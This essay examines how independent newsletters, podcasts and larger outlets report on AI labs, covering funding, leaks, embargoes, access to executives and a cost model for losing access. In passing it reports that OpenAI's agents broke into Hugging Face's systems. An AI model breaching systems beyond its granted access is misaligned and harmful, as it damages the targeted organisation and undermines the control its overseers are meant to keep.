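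Analysis can also attract paying subscribers. In 2022 Platformer reported that one piece, about a case the New York Times had already covered well, brought in 29 of them within 24 hours, worth $2,900 a year. If a day spent analyzing another newsroom's story can earn that much, it is hard to justify spending a week on a tip that may come to nothing.

Platformer's most relevant scoop of 2026 came in February, when *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed the team in recent weeks and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". Sam Altman had announced that Achiam would lead the team in September 2024, on the day Mira Murati said she was leaving.

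Closing the team was a smaller blow to safety than its name suggests. In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a model to do what people intend, but this team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. OpenAI also reassigned the team's staff rather than dismissing them. The story was still worth reporting because a company that often cites its mission had closed the team responsible for promoting it, and the public learned of this from a reporter.

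Other original stories from the months before April covered internal conversations at Meta about software that tracked employees to train AI, and a possible move to end funding for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Newton also exposed a supposed whistleblower who had used AI-generated evidence to support a viral post, and reported on Grammarly, a writing tool that had turned him into an AI editor without his consent.

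His columns on the labs more often begin with something already public. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Newton (2026) wrote about what outside researchers learned from information OpenAI gave them about its agents' break-in. He pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail, because the United States regulates AI companies so lightly. Ten days later, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) wrote about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose post about it had 159 million views. A note above the column disclosed that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.

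Columns like these help readers who have seen many alarming posts and don't know which to believe. But their analysis of a disclosure starts from what the company, or someone who has left it, has chosen to make public.

### The change of schedule

In his April 2026 column, Newton explained that he wanted to report more because writing three columns a week left him time to make sense of the news, but not for what he called "deep digging and phone tag". He had taken occasional days off to report since the previous September, but they had not been enough.

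AI had also made part of the old product less valuable. In January he had built an automated briefing that found and summarised stories overnight, and he thought it chose stories about as well as he did. He expected chatbots to start doing news analysis next, especially for the executives and policy staff who read Platformer. Of the newsletter's three parts (reporting, analysis and links), that left reporting as the hardest to copy. An AI agent can summarise a leaked memo very well, but only after a source has trusted a reporter with it and somebody has published it.

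Under the new schedule, free readers get one column a week. Paying readers also get a second column on Thursdays, written as a reporter's notebook, and more stories whenever Newton has something to publish. He dropped the long list of links at the end of each column because Techmeme, a site that collects technology headlines, did it better.

The change has had little visible effect so far. The scoops Newton listed in April all came before it. Twelve Platformer headlines up to early October are mostly for commentary, on subjects such as Meta's new glasses, an antitrust ruling and OpenAI's latest products. Two are for interviews with business people about AI and work, a series he had promised in the April column. A column may contain original reporting that its headline doesn't mention, and six months is a short time to develop sources. But during those months Newton was also founding a company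 to make a twice-weekly show, which must have taken many of the hours he had hoped to free for reporting.

AI agents are a longer-term problem for the free edition, because someone who reads only an agent's summary of the column may never see the advertisement or the invitation to subscribe. *Was 2026 ‘peak newsletter’?* (Newton, 2026) discusses a Wall Street Journal report on slowing growth in the newsletter business. The Journal cited figures from the newsletter service Beehiiv, where AI bots made hundreds of millions of requests in 30 days but produced only 58,000 visits to its sites. One maker of AI tutorials told Newton that an agent now reads most of his email.

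Newton thought the most successful newsletters were doing as well as ever, while new ones struggled to get free readers to pay. In 2023 he had advised other writers to find a second product, like his podcast, that would bring in a larger audience.

### Hard Fork at The New York Times

Newton and Roose originally wanted to make a show called "Not Gonna Make It" about cryptocurrency and other technology trends of 2021. According to Roose in *Leaving The Times*, the Times turned it down. The journalist Kara Swisher then left her podcast there, creating a vacancy, and Hard Fork began in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later, and AI soon became the show's main subject.

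The Times owned and produced Hard Fork. Paula Szuchman, who ran the paper's audio department, edited every episode for the first several months, and the show later had its own executive producers. Unlike Platformer, Hard Fork therefore had a large organisation behind it, with editors who could tell the hosts they were wrong. The Times also had no need to please OpenAI, which it was suing for much of the show's run.

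In nearly four years and 200 episodes, Roose and Newton interviewed Altman twice, Dario Amodei twice and Demis Hassabis three times. They also talked to academics, teachers, students and doctors. Satya Nadella of Microsoft appeared at a live event in April 2026, according to *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency* (Roush, 2026).

That June, Roose announced that he would leave the Times in August. He wrote that he and Newton had realised they wanted to build something they would own, and that Platformer's success had persuaded him "not all journalists are bad with money". Hard Fork ended in mid-September.

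### Who pays for Machine Gods

In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) introduced the hosts' new company, Machine Gods Media. The show began in October 2026, appears twice a week in audio and video, and is due on NPR's member stations early in 2027. In its announcement, NPR (2026) called the deal a "major programming acquisition" but did not disclose the price or state whether its own editors would have the final say over an episode. Rachel Cohn, a former Hard Fork producer, has joined Machine Gods Media as a senior producer.

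Some of the money comes from sponsors. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that NPR+, the network's podcast subscription, lets members listen without sponsors' messages, which implies that everyone else hears them. Platformer's policy lets Newton read podcast advertisements or host sponsored segments, as long as the show identifies them.

Another part comes from the Tarbell Center's $480,000 grant, which a new company is likely to need renewed more than the Times would have.

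The arrangement clearly benefits the public, because Machine Gods is free and national radio should bring it listeners who would never pay $100 a year for a newsletter about the technology industry. Newton said in NPR's announcement that independent technology publications are always tempted to retreat behind a paywall or talk only to insiders.

The hosts call their approach "AI realism". According to Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they place themselves between sceptics who think language models have critical flaws and people who want the government to speed AI up. They said they had always resisted being "doomer journalists" but promised to take lab employees' warnings of catastrophe seriously. This may well be a sensible view of the evidence, but it is also convenient for an interview show, because neither executives nor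 their critics have an obvious reason to refuse an invitation.

### What an interview with a chief executive can do

Newton wrote that since the early weeks of Hard Fork, he and Roose had "quizzed" executives about how they planned to build their systems safely. A chief executive on a podcast has to answer without a press officer to draft the reply, and anyone can later compare the recording with what the company did. The hosts can also return to an earlier answer in a later interview. Unprepared answers can be revealing, as Karen Hao found when Greg Brockman hesitated over an easy question about OpenAI's spending.

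Executives decide whether to appear on Hard Fork, and they have plenty of friendlier outlets to choose from. OpenAI has bought a technology talk show, TBPN. Roose wrote that he and Newton tried above all to keep Hard Fork "a good hang". That helps explain why people listened every week, but it also gives the hosts a reason not to keep pressing guests on awkward questions.

An early episode of Hard Fork covered the collapse of FTX, and Newton remains "haunted by the fear" that if the show had started slightly earlier, Sam Bankman-Fried would have come on and beguiled the hosts. Bankman-Fried was accessible and talkative, but a friendly conversation with him would not have revealed what was in FTX's accounts.

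An on-the-record answer can still leave the main question unsettled. In an interview elsewhere, Altman called the 2023 reports about Q\* an unfortunate leak. This suggested that the project was real but left it unclear whether researchers had written to the board about it.

The dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts is another example. Altman said he had not known about the clause that threatened former employees' equity, and in an interview he could have kept repeating that answer. Kelsey Piper could challenge it because she had papers with his signature on them.

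So these interviews probably give executives an audience more often than they hold them to account, unless the hosts have evidence the guest can't easily deny. Roose and Newton are better placed to bring such evidence than most interviewers, because Newton has Platformer's sources and Roose drew on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026. They also have more to lose if a lab stops talking to them, because their reporting relies on that access.

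The hosts can also invite other guests. For the second episode of Machine Gods, they interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Both may have had a grievance, and listeners should allow for that. But neither needed OpenAI's permission to speak, and the hosts can ask Altman about what the researchers said the next time he agrees to come on.

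## Independent newsletters that do original reporting on AI labs

Platformer gets most of its funding from readers. Two other newsletters that investigate frontier labs, Obsolete and Transformer, have needed grants. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely writes Obsolete alone, and the Tarbell Center publishes Transformer.

Most AI newsletters summarise the news or argue about it, but a single issue can also break news. An issue of Transformer from the first week of March 2026 contained dozens of short items, many of them from newsrooms such as Bloomberg, the Financial Times and The Information. It also carried Veronica Irwin's analysis of how two rival groups of AI donors had spent money on elections in Texas and North Carolina, including a comment she had obtained from a former colleague of a congressional candidate.

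### Obsolete and OpenAI's restructuring

Lovely's *Original reporting* lists 11 articles from October 2024 to July 2025, mainly about OpenAI's attempt to change its legal structure. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its non-profit board would give up control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block the plan. Lovely's *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* collects seven articles on the dispute over the plan, from February to October 2025.

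Some of this work took time but hardly any money. In April 2025 Lovely reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks, a change Candela had announced on LinkedIn. Two days later, Obsolete published *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. Lovely had used securities filings, news reports and a start-up database to look into the directors' investments. He wrote that OpenAI listed ten directors as independent, and that at least seven of them or their spouses had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI.

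He was probably wrong to count Sam Altman, the chief executive, among the ten. A month later, OpenAI's lawyers named eight independent directors and left Altman out. The finding about investments doesn't depend on that, but fact-checkers look for this kind of mistake.

Later in April, Lovely obtained a 25-page letter in which more than 30 people, including former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates, urged the two attorneys general to stop the plan. Obsolete published *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* on the day the signatories made the letter public. Fortune covered the letter the same day, so any lead Obsolete had was short.

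### The letter to California's attorney general

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Lovely's most important story, published on May 17, was about what "control" would mean.

*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) was based on a 13-page letter, dated May 15, from OpenAI's lawyers to Attorney General Rob Bonta, answering a petition from a coalition of Californian non-profits. Lovely reported that Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, had sent him the letter. Aguilar was annoyed that OpenAI seemed to be suggesting that his group was working with Elon Musk. Readers seldom learn who supplied a leak, but here they could see that the source was one of OpenAI's opponents.

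Obsolete covered OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) under the headline "OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power". The headline was Obsolete's interpretation. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the non-profit would have sole power to appoint the new company's directors, could remove them at any time, for any reason, and would have consent rights over major decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

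In the next paragraph, the lawyers conceded that Delaware law would require the company's directors to balance OpenAI's mission against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affected. OpenAI's existing operating agreement, by contrast, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The non-profit could dismiss directors whose decisions it disliked, but it could not change their legal duties while they were in office. Lovely added that legal scholars could not find a case in which anyone had enforced a Delaware company's public benefit purpose in court.

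This was a substantial change, and people who read only that the non-profit would stay in control could easily miss it. But "a lot less power" was Lovely's interpretation. His article reported that the non-profit could fire directors, which Bloomberg had treated as an open question, but it left out the consent rights, which are evidence against his headline. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain, a separate group that opposed the restructuring, told Lovely he was glad about the power to hire and fire but called it "a far cry" from the direct control the non-profit already had.

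The lawyers also wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure, and that those who did invest had made near-term changes a condition. Lovely thought the first claim contradicted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed, though a round can be oversubscribed even if some investors stay away. The conditions suggest why OpenAI was in a hurry. Lovely reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion if the restructuring failed. SoftBank's finance chief said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed".

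One passage concerned the 2023 board crisis. The coalition had suggested that employees backed Altman's return because they had money at stake, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". But a former employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman told Lovely, "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included." This is one anonymous person's account of hundreds of people's motives, but it is consistent with the share sale under way that week.

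OpenAI did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. A copy of its letter is now online, so anyone can compare it with his article. The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, with conditions, and OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits.

### Anthropic's promise to define the next risk level

Lovely's other exclusive that month, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), did not rely on a leak. It reported that Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy did not publicly define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4). In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons.

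An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also said Anthropic could not change its commitments whenever it liked, because the board has to approve each revision.

After the article appeared, Anthropic contacted Lovely again to point out that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. He added this to the article, but replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing. He also clarified that a marked-up PDF, linked from Anthropic's page of past versions, discussed the change.

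The part of the story that held up was narrower than the first version. Anthropic had dropped part of a promise and recorded the change where few people would look, so "quietly" seems fair. But the subtitle's claim that Anthropic had released a risky model "without meeting requirements it previously promised" could make readers think the company had broken the policy then in force, which Lovely didn't show. When he reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that Anthropic had also weakened its security requirements about a week earlier. Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat.

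TIME published an article about the same model that day, with an interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Lovely had that article, the published policies and some replies from the press office. He noticed from these that the company's promises could shrink from one version of its policies to the next, nine months before TIME reported the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause.

### How Lovely pays for the work

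Lovely writes Obsolete without an outside owner or staff. Obsolete discloses that part of its funding comes from a grant by JueYan Zhang through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and that it keeps complete editorial independence. Lovely also earns money by selling articles to larger publications, including Nature, Bloomberg and The Verge, and was a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, which funds journalism and other causes. In a critical article about Anthropic, he disclosed that Omidyar had invested in the company.

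These other jobs take time away from the newsletter. Lovely spent nearly three years on a book, also called *Obsolete*, and posted nothing in the newsletter between December 15 and April 9, 2026, when he announced that he had finished it. During that gap, Anthropic dropped its pledge and Fortune found the Mythos files. Unlike a newsroom, a newsletter with one author has nobody else to cover the beat while that author writes a book. Lovely expected copies to ship in May, but the book came out at the end of September, which also delayed any money from sales.

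Lovely also argues in the book that the public should demand that companies stop trying to build machines that can replace human labour. A funder worried about AI would probably like that conclusion, though he could have reached it without the grant. Readers of his reporting should know his position, and he is open about it.

### How Transformer became a newsroom

Shakeel Hashim, who had worked in communications for the effective altruism movement, spent about a year sending a private weekly summary of AI news to hundreds of people in government, universities and non-profits. In 2024 he opened it to everyone as Transformer. He wrote in the launch post that support from the Tarbell fellowship, where he was a journalist in residence, allowed him to make everything free. He also warned that his funding and past jobs created "the potential for bias".

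In September 2025 Transformer announced that it was expanding from a mostly one-person newsletter into a team. Jasper Jackson joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor, and Celia Ford, formerly of Vox, as a reporter. According to Transformer's *We're hiring a Head of Audience*, by the spring of 2026 it had a newsroom of four and more than 11,000 subscribers, and wanted at least 20,000 by the end of the year. In October, Transformer listed six people on its staff page and named Coefficient Giving as its main funder. It promises that funders take no part in choosing or reviewing stories, and that it will disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder.

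Readers alone would struggle to pay for a team like this. *Transformer seeks a managing editor* (Roush, 2025) lists a salary of $100,000 to $145,000. At Platformer's price of $100 a year, Transformer would need 1,000 paying readers, or about one in 11 of the subscribers it had in spring 2026, to pay only the editor, at the bottom of that range.

The larger team has produced scoops about government as well as companies. On November 19, 2025, Transformer published the text of a draft executive order through which President Trump planned to challenge state AI laws. On December 11 it reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill, with language from California's SB 53. The version Hochul signed later that month was substantially similar to the Californian law.

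### American Resolve and the super PAC

One of Transformer's best investigations used public tax records. In January 2026 Hashim looked into Nathan Leamer, who ran the Digital First Project and had since become head of Build American AI. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given the super PAC $25 million.

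Hashim found that Digital First had no legal existence of its own. Leamer told him it was a project of American Resolve, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. A vice-president of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, had set up American Resolve in 2022, when Leamer was also a vice-president there. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* gives these figures from its filings:

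| Year | Income | Spending | Paid to Targeted Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 |

Over the two years, about 82% of American Resolve's spending went to the firm whose executive had created it. American Resolve spent nothing on payroll in 2022.

The filings did not show who had given the money or why. Hashim noted a 2022 Washington Post report that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. Digital First ran advertisements against TikTok in early 2023. This suggests that Meta may have paid for them, but doesn't establish it. The story also concerned a lobbyist's earlier work, and its only connection to OpenAI was through the super PAC.

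In his statement, Leamer accused Transformer's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Tarbell Center, of "an ideological crusade", but did not dispute the figures. Transformer printed the accusation and linked to its list of donors. Readers who shared his suspicions could check the figures in ProPublica's free database, where Hashim had found the filings.

A few months later, on May 3, Leamer texted Transformer that four separate entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". On June 1 OpenAI said publicly that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* contrasted the messages with that statement.

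A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI denied that it or the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Everyone could be telling the truth if Leamer used "OpenAI" to mean Brockman, whose money went to the super PAC, which funded Leamer's group. The messages are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI itself gave money, but better evidence that someone inside the operation thought of OpenAI as a funder with influence. OpenAI had been trying to persuade its own employees that it was not one.

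Transformer also commissions freelancers. In March 2026 it published Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that drew on interviews with 18 people. A former employee told her that Lehane's growing influence had contributed to some safety-minded colleagues' decisions to leave. Lapowsky was less certain which of OpenAI's aggressive tactics were his. OpenAI denied that he was involved in its legal strategy against the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, and the family's lawyer acknowledged having no evidence that he was.

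Lapowsky was a reporter in residence at Omidyar, as Lovely had been. A note below the profile mentioned the residency but not Omidyar's investment in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

Transformer's main funder has ties to Anthropic, so it is fair to ask whether the newsletter is as hard on Anthropic as on other labs. Of the 12 most recent headlines in its *Industry* archive in June 2026, two criticised OpenAI, one was about Google researchers surprised by a Pentagon deal, and none clearly criticised Anthropic. This is a small sample, and it covers months when Anthropic was in conflict with the Pentagon. Transformer has also told readers that Anthropic was the only disclosed donor to Leading the Future's main opponent, and its campaign finance tracker covers political giving by AI companies and their employees.

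### Former staff reporters and other solo writers

Several reporters have left large newsrooms to run their own newsletters, including Eric Newcomer from Bloomberg, Alex Kantrowitz from BuzzFeed News and Alex Heath from The Verge. Taylor Lorenz, who left the Washington Post, got an AI scoop when a marketing agency working for Build American AI tried to hire her. The agency was offering social media personalities sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. She wrote about the campaign in May 2026 for WIRED, which could provide editors and a larger audience.

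Someone also leaked OpenAI financial data to Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who is openly hostile to the industry and argues that AI is a bubble. In June 2026 Lovely wrote about the data, which he thought disproved the main claim behind Zitron's case. This was a useful check because both men are critics of the AI companies, and it was possible only because they had the leaked figures.

### Lawyers, editors and time

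A lawsuit could ruin a writer who works alone, as Casey Newton feared when he started Platformer. Legal trouble short of a lawsuit can also be stressful and expensive. When OpenAI subpoenaed its non-profit critics in 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought the demand to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Calvin is a lawyer himself, but a journalist working alone would have had to find and pay one.

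This probably influences which stories small newsletters choose. OpenAI would have struggled to sue Lovely for quoting its own letter to a public official, as would Targeted Victory over tax filings. An accusation of misconduct that rests on three anonymous employees is a much bigger risk for someone without a lawyer. Reporting that kind of story also takes longer. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent 18 months investigating Altman, and few newsletters could go that long without publishing.

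Newsletters can more easily do without editing, because readers and companies will point out mistakes for free. Anthropic did this for Lovely, but only after he had published the first version of his article. Transformer has a managing editor who can point out mistakes before publication, and in practice a foundation pays for that.

### How the stories reach more people

Independent reporters often need other outlets to repeat their work. In spring 2025, when Transformer was less than a year old, it told job applicants that The New York Times, Politico and Axios, among others, had cited it, but did not specify the stories. OR Books' *Garrison Lovely* lists citations of his work in The New Yorker, The Atlantic and ProPublica, also without naming the articles. Neither claim shows how widely a particular scoop spread, and both organisations had a reason to promote the work, since Transformer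 was recruiting and OR Books sells books.

Lovely takes a more direct approach and writes for the larger outlets himself. In August 2026 TIME published his article on the lessons of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He also let another newsletter, AI Supremacy, run his April 2025 article on the restructuring as a guest post for its paying readers.

Newsletters also repeat one another's reporting. In September 2026, Lovely used Leamer's messages in Obsolete to argue that hardly anyone except OpenAI's employees believed the company was separate from Leading the Future. He credited Transformer and Irwin, but dated the message naming OpenAI as a funder to June. Transformer's article dates it to May 3, about four weeks before OpenAI published its denial, so Leamer could not have been responding to the denial.

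## Company access: embargoes, previews, exclusive interviews and the price of losing them

Obsolete and Transformer got most of their exclusives from public records, leaked letters and messages from sources. Larger outlets also use access that the labs offer them, such as briefings before a launch or interviews with the chief executive. A company can withdraw this access, and an outlet that relies on it has to consider that risk before publishing a story the company won't like.

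### How OpenAI launched GPT-5

About two weeks before releasing GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, OpenAI invited Simon Willison, a software developer who reviews AI models on his blog, to a "preview event" at its headquarters. He wrote in *Previewing GPT-5* that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release waiver. He did not know which model he would see, but suspected it might be GPT-5.

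OpenAI invited five developers to try the new models early: Willison, Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang. They spent a couple of hours with the models while a professional crew filmed. Some had large audiences. Browne, for example, makes videos about programming, and Wang co-hosts the podcast and newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's video went on YouTube, and most of Willison's part was about drawings of pelicans, his usual test for a new model.

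When Willison published his review, he told readers about the conditions and said he had been paid for his time filming. He is not a newspaper reporter, and a newspaper would not normally let a reporter take money from a company to appear in its video. Casey Newton's ethics policy also rules out paid work for companies he covers.

Much less is public about OpenAI's arrangements with newsrooms, because reporters seldom describe the terms of a briefing. Usually a press officer offers reporters the announcement, a call with people who worked on the product and perhaps a trial of it, all under an embargo. A reporter who hasn't accepted the embargo can publish immediately after learning the same facts from an employee, but one who accepts it and then breaks it can expect to miss the next briefing.

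The timing of the coverage suggests that OpenAI used an embargo for GPT-5. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025) said that OpenAI would present the model by livestream at 10 a.m. Pacific, and that Perplexity, Cursor and Microsoft seemed ready to offer it "as soon as the embargo lifts". Fortune's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) is timestamped 1 p.m. Eastern, exactly when the livestream was due to begin. Fortune therefore probably had the main facts beforehand, unless it posted a short version and filled it in later.

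The Information seems to have relied more on the public livestream. In *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Is One-Size-Fits-All*, Palazzolo and Holmes cited it for the news that OpenAI was withdrawing its older models from users. Subscribers could have watched the livestream for free, which may be why the headline also referred to the cost of a different model.

By the following evening, ordinary users had tried GPT-5 too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) contrasted their reactions with Sam Altman's months of promotion. It noted that some people with early access had praised the model with reservations, and quoted Willison calling it "my new favorite model". Willison had also told readers that GPT-5 was "not a dramatic departure" from earlier models, so the invitation and the payment had not made his review uncritical. But OpenAI had decided who could publish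 a considered opinion on the first day, and a wider range of opinions took another day to reach the news.

### Who got GPT-6 Astra early

A writer invited to one launch may not get early access to the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Willison (2026) said he would write more once he had access. Meanwhile, he reported results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which scored Astra level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index.

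People who had used Astra before the launch were more enthusiastic. One tester wrote, in a post that appears in Code Newsletter, "This is the best model I've ever used. Period." The tester and Artificial Analysis could both be right, since the index combines many tests and the tester was especially impressed by games, slides and control of a web browser. But someone who read only the early testers on launch day would have had a more favorable view of how Astra compared with its rivals.

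OpenAI had no obvious reason to punish Willison, whose GPT-5 review was friendly. According to ZURB's *OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra, then locked out paying users*, OpenAI gave the model to corporate cybersecurity customers first and then to influencers, while many paying subscribers also had to wait. Altman apologised for a "messy rollout". A freeze-out can be hard to recognise. A reporter who hears nothing before a launch may have offended the company, or the company may be disorganised, and it has no duty to explain which.

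Launch-day coverage can still be sceptical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quoted an OpenAI research vice-president, but it also warned that nobody yet knew whether Astra could do advanced work without critical errors, and reminded readers of OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had breached Hugging Face's systems. A reporter can add this context in an hour, but testing whether the new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes takes much longer than the launch lasts.

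### How a company chooses an interviewer

A company can brief dozens of reporters for a launch, but it has to pick one outlet for an exclusive interview or profile. The reporter's reputation is one consideration. Steven Levy, who writes for Wired and has covered technology for more than four decades, sat in on meetings at Anthropic and interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. In a May 2025 interview with CJR, Levy said he thought his reputation for telling fair stories had helped him get that access. He also said he was always open with companies about where a story was going.

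Levy had also profiled OpenAI. He said AI companies "want their stories told" because they are involved in something "pretty scary", so it is in their interest to let a journalist in "somewhat". An AI lab needs customers, employees and governments to trust it with a technology it describes as dangerous. A profile by a respected reporter may build that trust better than the company's own blog.

With Facebook, by contrast, Levy lost access even though the company considered his work fair. Mark Zuckerberg invited him to his home in 2018, while Levy was writing a book about the company. After the book came out, Facebook told Levy that he had done "a fair job" and that "no one will ever get this access again". Five years later, he had not interviewed Zuckerberg again. Levy did not think Zuckerberg had anything against him, and the two had exchanged friendly texts after publication. Facebook seems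 to have decided to give fewer journalists access in general, rather than to exclude Levy personally.

Levy's explanation was that Zuckerberg no longer needed publications like Wired because he could reach people through podcasters who would not press him, including one who asked him where he went to college. AI companies have the same option, and OpenAI has bought a talk show.

Journalists who cover politics also credit their access to a reputation for fairness. Chris Whipple, who wrote a major Vanity Fair article about Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff, said in CJR's *How Does Access Work Now?* that she spoke to him despite advice not to because she had read his earlier book on White House chiefs of staff and expected a fair hearing. But the subject decides what counts as fair. A company may pass over a reporter whose critical stories were accurate, and readers will never know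 that it considered anyone else.

The outlet's audience also matters. Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, told Axios in May 2025 that the company planned to triple her team by the end of the year (*Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team*, 2025). Axios publishes a newsletter for people who work in corporate communications, so the story was likely to reach potential applicants. Anthropic also spoke to TIME about the end of its safety pledge, which led to a less welcome headline.

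### What happens in the interview

Companies and reporters also agree on how the reporter may use an answer. "On the record" means the reporter can quote the speaker by name. "On background" usually means the reporter can use the information without naming the speaker. Levy told CJR that on his first visit to Microsoft, in 1984, he just phoned to say he was coming. He talked to Steve Ballmer and then met Bill Gates, with no press officer present. Today, he said, even the head of a four-person start-up may have a public relations firm that wants to sit in.

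Interview time is also limited. Taffy Brodesser-Akner, a feature writer for the New York Times Magazine, said in CJR's collection of interviews that subjects usually offered her two hours, "which is always ninety minutes". Many interviewers ask their hardest questions first in case the meeting ends early. She prefers to let people tell their version and then ask for more time, because starting with hard questions scares them off. That works only if the subject agrees to continue, which the busy head of a frontier lab may not do.

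Some interviewers give guests more control. Matthew Belloni, who covers Hollywood for the newsletter company Puck, said film stars could choose among many podcasts that would ask nothing uncomfortable and would probably cut an awkward answer on request. Chris Black, who co-hosts the podcast How Long Gone, said his show never lets guests approve questions or hear an episode in advance. Neither was talking about AI companies, but listeners to any chief executive's interview would benefit from knowing what control the guest had.

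### What reporters gain and lose

Access gives reporters facts they could not have planned to look for. When Levy started his Anthropic profile, he did not know that Claude would become one of its themes. In meetings, he noticed that employees kept mentioning the model and treated it as a kind of colleague. He argued that both critics and supporters could use such details, because he had recorded how the company worked and what its staff told him.

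A reporter with access to a company can also ask about subjects the company would rather avoid. Levy's profile of Microsoft was largely about its success, but he also requested interviews about the European Commission's investigation into its treatment of Slack, a competitor. He thought the awkward material made the whole article more credible.

Kristian (2022), in *What Happens When Reporters Are Barred From the Story*, accepted that access journalism was often little more than public relations, but argued that relying entirely on public material does not make reporters more accurate. Garrison Lovely's article on Anthropic's safety policy illustrates this, because the company pointed out a relevant part of the policy only after he had published. An earlier, fuller conversation might have improved the first version.

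The main argument against access is that the company controls it. When OpenAI schedules a launch for Thursday morning, reporters have to spend part of that day covering it, even if they had planned to call former employees. Axios reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. A reporter could easily have filled that week with news the companies had scheduled.

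Reporters may also feel grateful to the people they cover, or come to like them. Jemele Hill spent six years reporting on Michigan State University's football and basketball teams, then asked for a different beat because she worried about "getting too chummy" with them. Michael Wolff, who has written several books about Trump, told the same magazine that he did not believe a reporter could get too close. He has some reason to think so, since his books have embarrassed people who gave him access. But he could move on to other subjects after each book, whereas a reporter assigned to OpenAI needs the company to keep answering questions.

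A reporter who relies on access to a lab has to worry about losing it. An editor considering a damaging story may wonder whether the lab will give its next interview to a competitor, and how much that would hurt the publication.

### The price of a freeze-out

The editor's decision can be put as a simple calculation. An outlet that cares only about money should publish if the gain from the story is greater than the chance of a freeze-out multiplied by the value of the access it would lose:

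gain > chance of freeze-out × value of access

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two outlets have the same damaging story about an AI lab. One relies on subscriptions, and the story brings in 500 new subscribers worth $1,000 each, or $500,000. The other sells advertising at $10 per thousand views, and its version gets two million views, which bring in $20,000. Each outlet has a 50% chance of losing access worth $100,000, so the expected cost to each is $50,000.

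| | Subscription outlet | Advertising outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the story | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost of a freeze-out | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Net result | $450,000 gain | $30,000 loss |

Only the subscription outlet profits, although the advertising outlet may have reached far more people. To cover the risk of losing access, the subscription outlet would need 50 new subscribers, while the advertising outlet would need five million views or a less than 20% chance of being cut off.

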